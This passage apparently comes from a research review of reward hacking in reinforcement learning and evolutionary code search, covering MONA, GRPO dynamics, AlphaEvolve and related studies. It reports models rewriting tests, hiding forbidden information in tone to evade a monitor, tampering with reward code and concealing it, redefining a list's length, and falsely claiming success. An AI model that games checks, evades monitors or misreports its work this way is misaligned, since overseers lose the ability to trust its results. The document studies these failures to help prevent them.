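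The main theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. For these tasks, if the set of policies is rich enough, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking under both models or all have the same value under one of them. A set is rich enough if it contains an open subset, meaning a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, together with all sufficiently small variations of it. The set of all policies with fixed action probabilities in each state qualifies, and so does the set of nearly optimal ones.

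The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If two models don't rank all policies identically, they must differ on some pair. Either they rank the pair in opposite orders, which is the definition of exploitable, or one model ranks the two policies equally and the other doesn't. The theorem shows that at least one pair must be ranked in opposite orders. It doesn't establish how large these reversals are or whether a planner will find them, and it doesn't strictly cover tasks with continuous actions.

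A second theorem limits the size of the reversals. It sets a safe horizon, the number of steps a planner can look ahead without the two models disagreeing by more than a chosen amount ε in opposite directions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. The horizon here is the effective one, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which rewards count for less with each step. If a designer tolerates reversals of up to 1 point and the model is off by at most 1 percent, H is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model that is off by at most 0.01 percent, so planning about ten times further ahead takes a model a hundred times more accurate.

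This is a worst-case guarantee. In one three-state example, the largest actual reversal was 0.66 points, while the formula allowed for up to 8.79. A planner can therefore often look further ahead than H without trouble, but the guarantee does not apply beyond H.

### Optimizing one step at a time

A shorter horizon can also prevent exploits of the specification, even with a perfect model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *MONA* with Camera Dropbox, a grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block enter the hole. But there are two blocks, and if the agent uses one to obstruct the camera's view, it can push both into the hole. The point for the second block outweighs the step penalty if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

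Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because it requires at least two steps that earn the high reward only together. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so a planner blocks it only if it looks far enough ahead to include the second point.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a horizon too, even if the agent doesn't plan when it acts, because training gives each action credit for the rewards that follow. Cutting the horizon to one step removes the incentive to set up a later exploit, but it also removes the incentive to prepare for the intended solution. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) therefore adds an approval reward, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later:

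- Ordinary training maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected future rewards.
- MONA maximizes the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.

The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. The agent then has no reason to block the camera unless the overseer thinks blocking it is a good idea. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the exploit, as long as they see no benefit in the steps that prepare for it.

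In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates the best action from the exact rules of the grid. They based the approval on a policy that pushes in a single block as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent also pushed in a single block, but with a longer horizon it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, there were some horizons at which the agent completed the task without blocking the camera.

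### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It could then pass them with code that didn't solve the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step with the later success of the code. The model trained with MONA had a lower observed score, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. They ran both methods with ten random seeds.

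The models tried multi-step hacks under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced the hacks. In this experiment, MONA prevented the exploit by changing which behaviors training selected rather than by keeping the models from proposing it.

In the other experiment, the model summarized an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

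The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but it rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not drop, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

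In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. With ordinary training, it still hid the information in the tone. They think this happened because Gemini tended not to mention nationality before training, so training rarely had an open mention to reinforce. The model's initial tendencies thus seem to have determined which way of carrying out the exploit it found, even though the specification favoured another.

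### What a short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because expert overseers would not have approved of it in advance. MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the future reward an expert would get after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best action at every step. With perfect approval, it finds the best policy. But MONA loses more performance when a good strategy depends more on steps the overseer doesn't understand.

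It also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate, because a whole program written in one step leaves more room for an exploit than a single line does.

The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the tone affected the fixed copy's decisions. The approval now measured the outcome, which brought back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

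A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that ends at −91. An agent with a short horizon can similarly stumble into the first step of an exploit if that step earns an immediate reward, and then find the rest within its horizon. MONA removes the incentive to prepare an exploit several steps in advance, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't reach one.

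## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model already has habits when reinforcement learning begins, such as Gemini's tendency to avoid mentioning nationality in the loan experiment. These habits come mostly from text that people wrote, and they determine which solutions the search is likely to try first.

### What the model already knows

Pretraining makes a language model more likely to produce an intended solution, but it can also make exploits more likely. Random typing would produce the 11 characters of "return True" about once in 6 billion trillion tries. A language model that writes code produces them often, sometimes where they make a failing test pass.

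*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model exploiting its test while generating training data. The task gives a model several numbers and a target, and the model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. The reward depends only on whether the test passes. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 sample solutions, and it occasionally changed the test when it failed to find a valid expression. About 1.2 percent of the solutions that passed were exploits.

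A small model may very rarely produce a given exploit before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. One such judge accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63 percent of problems. But before training, Qwen used this trick or any of 13 other known kinds in only 19 of 174,760 answers.

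### Sampling and reinforcement in GRPO

Most of the experiments here use GRPO, the method that Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies. It compares responses to the same prompt by giving each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the words in a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. For a group of eight with a pass-or-fail reward, the advantages are:

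| Responses that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if at least one response in the group contains it. In a group of eight, the reinforcement is strongest when the exploit succeeds and the other seven responses fail. Small groups can easily miss rare behaviour, whether it is an exploit or an intended solution. With four responses per group, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only 0.4 percent of groups.

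Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests how much the starting frequency matters. The company's researchers had a Llama model with 1 billion weights write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. They repeated this with six words and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained the word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half |
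|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The starting shares are all multiples of 1 in 640, so the three rarest words probably appeared only once, twice and three times in the initial sample, too few for their exact order to mean much. With 128 stories per step, the model would at first have used "Tuesday" about once every five steps, which was enough for the word to spread.

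Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency is low enough to be safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to take hold. Six words are too few to establish this for every frequency, but the results of Lyu and colleagues are compatible with it. In their three runs without added exposure to the tricks, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. At the tricks' natural frequency, even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. In their other runs, no exploit took hold until it had been rewarded at least 234 times, which would take nearly 8,000 steps at that rate.

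Reinforcement can also make a behaviour more likely before the model has ever tried it, because the same weights produce everything the model writes. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and the shares for eight other words changed by more than 5 points. The model had moved towards a different kind of story. An exploit that no group contains gets no direct reinforcement, but it can become more likely if it tends to accompany behaviour that is reinforced.

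### Which exploit comes first

When a specification has several flaws, the order in which training finds them depends on both the model and the scoring. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the probability that the model uses the trick, and a is the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, if the model uses a trick 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, the exposure is about 6 rewards per step.

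To vary p, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model by training it to imitate 2,000 examples. These were its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with tricks. They then did 36 main training runs with seven different judges, including the three runs without added tricks. An exploit took hold in 12 runs, and the trick with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of these runs, and the trick that the model used most often was first in only 2.

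They also did six runs with just two tricks, chosen so that the model used one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The trick with the higher exposure again came first every time. In four of these runs, it was the one the model used more often.

In three of those four runs, the trick that the judge accepted more often took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit and had replaced it by the end. This happened because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Once one trick fills most of each group, its acceptance rate is roughly that average, so only a trick that the judge accepts more often has a positive advantage on average. In the fourth run, the higher-scoring trick had disappeared from the model's answers and never came back, so the search was locked in to the first exploit even though a better one still existed.

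Exposure can help predict which trick wins even though Deng and colleagues found that a model's initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacks become dominant. Lyu and colleagues mostly compared tricks within a run, where the learning rate, the problems and the competition from correct answers were the same for all of them. Deng and colleagues compared different models and training settings, where all of these can change.

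### Competition from correct answers

Training reinforces an exploit less when the model can already do the task, because the exploit has to outscore the other attempts in its group. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which problems they used. The untrained model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

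The judges accepted tricks equally often in both sets. But an accepted trick got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easier ones, because fewer of the answers it was compared with were correct. The problems in the two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

Models can also learn exploits on very easy tasks. In another experiment, Prime Intellect asked the model for short texts that followed a list of formatting rules, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model got marks only for following every rule at once, it almost never succeeded, and half of its texts contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it got full marks almost automatically, reaching that share took 47 or 51 steps. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model could gradually improve by following more of seven rules. If every response gets the same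 marks for the task, only the hidden word can make one score higher than another.

This makes some obvious precautions unreliable. When Prime Intellect banned words containing the letter "v", which excludes "silver", the hack spread further because the ban also made full marks harder to get. In a separate test, instructing the model not to write about metals made the hack appear at step 41 instead of step 64. The instruction may have made "silver" more likely by mentioning metals. A model with 3 billion weights also hacked sooner with this instruction, at step 53 instead of 66.

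The order of problems also affects the competition between hacks and correct programs. Deng and colleagues found that starting with the easiest problems, a common choice in training, made hacks dominant earlier than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when the model has already discovered a hack and writes few correct programs to compete with it.

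### Early success in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, in text versions of the 2017 grids. The prompt showed the current grid, identified the symbol that represented the model and listed the four possible moves, but did not mention laps, supervisors or rewards. Each episode lasted up to 50 moves, and GRPO compared episodes in groups of four.

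Before training, all four models performed very badly. In Boat Race, their observed scores averaged between −24 and −36 and their intended scores between −23 and −29. During training, all four learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. The two largest reached an observed score of about +22, while their intended score ended near 0. The untrained models had shown no such gap, so reinforcement learning on the observed score produced it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found a similar difference between two released models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been through reinforcement learning, hacked more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3.

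Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure caused by the model's competence. The model can read the grid well enough to find the nearest reward immediately, GRPO reinforces that behavior, and no group of sampled attempts ever contains a full lap.

This explains why the models never found laps, but finding them might not have helped. Driving laps and stepping back and forth each earn about 25 points in 50 moves, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.1 by driving proper laps. Çağatan and Zhao give the maximum observed score as about 50, but they estimated this from the 2017 study, which used longer episodes. Laps earn far more on the intended score, about 48 compared with 0, but only a point or two more on the score GRPO uses.

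In Absent Supervisor, a model clearly scores higher if it uses the exploit, which is to take the short path whenever the supervisor is away. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-weight model reached observed scores of about 25 and intended scores of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-weight model reached an observed score of about 40 and an intended score of about 25.

Both of these gaps are 15 points, which is what a model would lose on the intended score by taking the short path in every unsupervised episode. The larger model's observed score was also about 15 points higher. This would fit a model that had learned to take the long path when supervised, avoiding a 30-point penalty in half of the episodes. If so, the larger model still used the exploit when unsupervised. Training of the largest model stopped before its scores had settled, so these figures are approximate.

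The clearest lock-in occurred in Island Navigation, a grid where the reward matched what the designers wanted. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the episode. This scored badly, but better than wandering for 50 moves, so GRPO reinforced it. Reaching the goal scores about 45, but most runs never learned to reach it. One run with a 14-billion-weight model did, but the other runs at that size did not reach the goal reliably.

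### Attempts to restore exploration

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to break this pattern:

- **Exploration prompts.** They told the model to consider unexplored parts of the grid and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first but then settled on the short path as before.
- **Longer memory.** They showed the model its last ten moves instead of two, so that it could notice when it was repeating itself. This made no difference.
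- **Finer credit.** A variant of GRPO called GiGPO also compares different actions from the same position, so it can reward single moves and not just whole episodes. It led to the same results as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- **Entropy bonuses.** A small bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

In a language model, an entropy bonus spreads probability over the next word, which varies how the model phrases its reasoning more than the route it takes. This is a weakness because, as Çağatan and Zhao point out, exploring a grid requires a model to stick with a different route for many moves.

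Absent Supervisor is also a poor place to show that exploration helps, because a model that explores thoroughly will find that the exploit scores higher. In Boat Race, the researchers did not try the exploration prompts or finer credit, but stating the goal helped a model they had not trained, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. When they told it to complete laps, its intended score rose from −9 to 22 and its observed score from −20 to 7.

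Exploration worked much better in *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to rewrite search queries. The reward measured how highly the relevant documents ranked in the top ten results. When the researchers reproduced earlier methods, the models tended to copy the user's query unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the original queries already scored 0.663, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score.

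An earlier prompt had told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Wang and colleagues replaced this with a prompt that encouraged exploration, then added a small penalty for copying:

| Training setup | Queries the model changed | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to keep the query if no better one is found | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt to explore | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Prompt to explore, plus a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

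Like the loop in Boat Race, copying was easy for the model to find immediately and reliably earned reward. But here the alternatives could score higher, so selection kept them once the prompt got the model to try them. The penalty, unlike the prompt, changes the specification. It slightly lowered the search score, perhaps because some queries could not be improved.

That also makes it debatable whether copying is an exploit. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking, but a designer who wants good search results would be happy to keep a query that already produces them. Either way, the experiment shows that more exploration can lead a model to abandon an easy shortcut when another strategy scores higher on the same measure.

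### Able to hack, but not inclined to

Exploits can also be rare because a model seldom looks for them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and one secure checker tests whether the code really works. Some exploits need only a particular comment in the code, while a harder one lets the submitted code alter the inputs that the checker uses to calculate the expected answers. Hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as details such as logs or error messages, make it possible to work out the exploit.

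EleutherAI, a research organisation, expected reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking but had trouble getting it to happen. Its researchers mainly used Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and let models try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

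The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent.

The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits but differed in how often they proposed them. EleutherAI suspects this difference is also why Qwen learned to hack so slowly during reinforcement learning, since training can only reinforce hacks that the model tries. The test doesn't confirm this explanation, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS on examples and had not yet trained it by reinforcement learning.

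Differences between model families also depend on the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in another coding environment, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion weights all ended training with hacking rates between 45 and 50 percent. Qwen's lower tendency to hack in djinn therefore may not carry over to other environments.

### Learning exploits before training

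Researchers can directly change an exploit's starting frequency by adding examples of it to the fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on the Countdown task by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the task, although they could have rewritten the test at any time.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on o4-mini's solutions before reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, which removed failures but left about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples. Filtering training data by observed score is itself a round of selection, and it does not separate exploits from correct answers.

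After fine-tuning on the same examples, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating in several of them within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated on more than 96 percent of problems, while Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent and Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

More examples generally made cheating start sooner. Khalifa and colleagues also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. Llama 3.2-3B came to cheat on about 80 percent of problems with all three shares, and only the speed differed. Qwen2.5-3B came to cheat on about 19 percent of problems with the 5 percent share and on roughly half with the larger shares.

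Lyu and colleagues also saw tricks take hold more often when the tricks made up a larger share of the examples, although the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. In their core runs, which used four of the judges, no trick took hold when it made up 0.3 percent of the examples. Tricks took hold in 2 of 112 cases at 1.2 percent, and in 7 of 112 at 4 percent.

Examples may also determine which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples, changed the target number to match a sum it could produce. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test, much as o4-mini had. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the examples taught a particular method and not just a tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

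Descriptions of reward hacks can serve the same purpose as examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about reward hacks, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. One hack made a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail it. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real coding environments vulnerable to these hacks, and it learned to use them. It also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Because the researchers supplied the exploits, their results are better evidence of what happens after a model discovers one than of how often it would do so unaided.

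### From flattery to reward tampering

A model can also learn a serious exploit by first learning easier ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious flaws. In the first, it could earn reward by flattering a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. They then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

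The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model that had not gone through the series never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. A true rate above about 3 in 100,000 would probably have produced at least one case, so the series seems to have raised the rate more than 40-fold.

The easier exploits made reward tampering more reachable, in the sense used for other kinds of search. Each one rewarded the model for behaviour related to editing the reward code, though none involved editing it. Such a series can arise by accident, since an ordinary collection of training tasks may contain both minor and serious flaws.

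Denison and colleagues measured how often the model tampered on the final task, but they did not train it on that task, so their results do not show how training would have changed the rate. The model tampered about once in 730 attempts, which is close to how often the Llama model used "Tuesday" at first. After a hundred steps of training, that word appeared in nearly half of the Llama model's stories. Tampering might spread in the same way if training rewarded it, although the two experiments used different models, tasks and training methods.

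## Language models writing the variants in evolutionary search

A language model can also take part in a search without its weights changing, as in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. The model writes programs, and the search selects among them.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

As in other evolutionary searches, each round builds on some of the better programs found so far, but a language model writes the mutations. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new program. Scored programs go into an archive, which supplies the parents for later rounds.

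The archive can preserve variety as quality-diversity search does, with niches based on features such as complexity. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that does this. OpenEvolve also runs several separate populations, or islands, that occasionally exchange programs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists the main differences between the two DeepMind systems:

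| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Yes |
| What the model sees | Previous solutions only | Rich context and feedback |

AlphaEvolve needs far fewer tries, but each try has more room to do something unexpected.

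In most of the mathematical experiments, the evolved program was itself a search method. The evaluator ran it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored the best mathematical object it found. A single call to the language model could therefore produce a program that searched through millions of objects with little compute. If one object in a million exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a few thousand direct proposals from the model would probably miss it, but a program that tries a million independent objects has a 63 percent chance of finding one.

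### What changes when the mutations aren't blind

A language model mostly writes code that runs, whereas blind mutation alters code with no information about what it does. In 90 runs by Peng and colleagues, the systems evaluated at least 5,400 candidate programs, and only 131 evaluations failed, not counting responses from which OpenEvolve couldn't extract a valid edit. With fewer broken candidates, a search can test more working programs on the same budget, which gives it more chances to find exploits as well as intended solutions.

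A language model can also use information about the evaluator. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the task was to stack blocks so that they extended as far as possible over the edge of a table. The prompt described the scoring code, which rejected any stack too close to tipping. The model derived the correct formula and placed the blocks two rounding tolerances inside the limit. That solution was legitimate, but a model using the scoring code in this way could just as well find a rounding error to exploit. Blind mutation can also exploit a flaw in an evaluator, but only by chance, as when the program-repair system deleted the file of correct answers.

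### Conditions checked only at sample points

In the mathematical experiments, researchers observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. One common source was a leaky verifier, an evaluator that accepts some invalid solutions because it checks only an approximation of the real condition.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and a lower average earns a better score. The best valid average is 0. An evaluator that checks only the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would accept

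f(x) = −A sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them. Its average is −A/2, so a larger A always improves the score. Checking 1,001 evenly spaced points doesn't help much, because the search can replace the 10 with 1,000. Checking random points would catch this function, but 1,000 random points would still miss a dip that covers a thousandth of the interval 37 percent of the time.

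Something similar happened on the first problem the researchers tried. They wanted a non-negative function f that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, even at the worst shift t between 0 and 1:

score = min over t of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually suggested a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored above the proven limit.

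If they tried the problem again, the researchers would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. For such functions, the overlap is linear in the shift t between multiples of the step width, so its minimum must lie at one of finitely many points. An evaluator can therefore find the minimum over all shifts by checking only those points.

### An exploit found without knowing the problem

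Another case involved graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs (strictly, mathematical limits of large graphs). The evaluator plotted each one's two densities as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

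The flaw was that the true minimum curves above some of those lines. For example, one graph has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles, and another has an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, the line between them passes through a triangle density of 0.133, but a large graph with that edge density must have a triangle density of at least about 0.142. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines left out as much of the area under the true minimum as possible, which made its total area smaller than the true one.

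The researchers fixed this by replacing the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of them. With the two graphs above, the evaluator would use a triangle density of 0.222 at an edge density of 0.6. That is too high, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by finding a real graph that does better. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution.

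The researchers had not told AlphaEvolve what the problem was, only that it had to return 100 lists of numbers. The language model therefore had little basis for recognising that its solution broke the problem's rules, and the scores were enough to lead the search to that solution. The researchers could spot the exploit because the true minimum was already known, but on an open problem an invalid solution might be mistaken for a discovery.

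A result that contradicts expectations can also be right. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results differed from what the researchers believed was the full answer. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities they conjectured from AlphaEvolve's results.

### What mathematicians saw in practice

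*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but includes no count of the cases, so it gives no discovery rate.

One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, the len function uses the object's own length method, so a program can define a list that contains three points but has a length of 1,000. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but it controls what that function receives. Random mutations would be very unlikely to produce this trick, since it takes several lines of code that make sense only together.

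Before an experiment started, a separate language model checked the setup for known kinds of reward hack. Bäuerle and colleagues found this useful, but hacks still commonly emerged during the search. Participants often ran a short experiment first, looked at pictures of the resulting constructions, closed any loophole they found and started again. One said that when they thought the search was doing well, it was often cheating.

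Closing loopholes can conflict with giving the search enough guidance. One participant wanted to find a small number of flat cuts that together sliced every edge of a shape. Scoring only the number of cuts didn't show AlphaEvolve whether it was getting closer. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would show this, but the participant warned that slicing 99 percent of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without settling on one.

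### The AI CUDA Engineer

An exploit of this kind appeared in published results in February 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

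Outside users tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. Sakana AI then added a correction to its announcement. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the evaluation more robust and was revising its paper and results.

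Speed is an especially risky score to use with a weak correctness check. A kernel that skips the calculation can run faster than any kernel that does it, so once the search finds such an exploit, selection favors it over every legitimate solution.

### Scores on new instances

A common test for this problem is to rescore the winning programs on data that the search never used. Peng and colleagues did this for online bin packing, in which a program places items into bins one at a time as they arrive. They compared OpenEvolve with their own system, AgenticEvolve, in which a language model works in a continuous conversation and can run its own experiments before it submits a program. They also tested a "No-analysis" version without the experiments.

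The table shows the results with one of their three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scores are the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. Best Fit is the standard rule that every search started from.

| Method | Instances used for selection | Fresh instances |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 6.55 | 6.39 |
| OpenEvolve | 5.74 | 5.85 |
| No-analysis | 5.54 | 5.69 |
| AgenticEvolve | 3.42 | 3.72 |

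AgenticEvolve improved on Best Fit by 3.13 points on the instances used for selection and by 2.67 points on fresh ones, so most of its gain carried over. It had the best scores with all three models but also the largest drop on fresh instances, though the drop never exceeded 0.3 points. Testing on fresh instances can detect programs tailored to particular instances, but not a flaw in the evaluator if the same evaluator scores the fresh instances.

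### An audit of 103 runs

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the language models tried to access the evaluator. They audited all 90 reported runs on bin packing and a factory-scheduling task, plus 13 earlier attempts that they repeated after technical failures. The models could not see the instances that determined their scores, but the candidate programs ran as ordinary processes on the same computer, with no sandbox to block access to other files.

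When a program crashed, the model received an error report. In the 90 reported runs, 120 of the 131 failed evaluations revealed where the evaluator was stored. No program used this location, and no run read the hidden instances or any other file outside its own directory.

In two runs, the model used error reports to get information back from its programs. Both were No-analysis runs on bin packing, in which the model was not supposed to be able to run experiments. In one, the model first submitted a program to test whether it would see the text of an error message. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 packing rules on invented data and then deliberately crashed, putting the rankings in the error message. In the other, a program returned its internal counters in the same way. Neither run sent back any hidden data.

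These two runs don't contain exploits in the strict sense, because a failed evaluation earns no score. But they show a route that blind evolution would have trouble following. The first test used up an evaluation and gained nothing by itself, so a search that keeps only improvements would have discarded it. The language model could build on the test because the result was still in its conversation.

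In three other runs, models tried to work out the hidden instances from the scores, for example by guessing the random seed that had generated them. All three attempts failed, though one model claimed success. Only 1.1 percent of its item sizes were correct, about what random guessing would produce with 81 possible sizes.

### How much the low count shows

Finding no case in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The result also applies only to these two tasks and three small, cheap models. The tasks offered plenty of honest ways to improve, and the instructions explained how to generate similar instances, so the models had less need for the hidden instances. Peng and colleagues searched the code, outputs and written reasoning for suspicious patterns, then reviewed every match by hand, so the audit could find only what those records contained.

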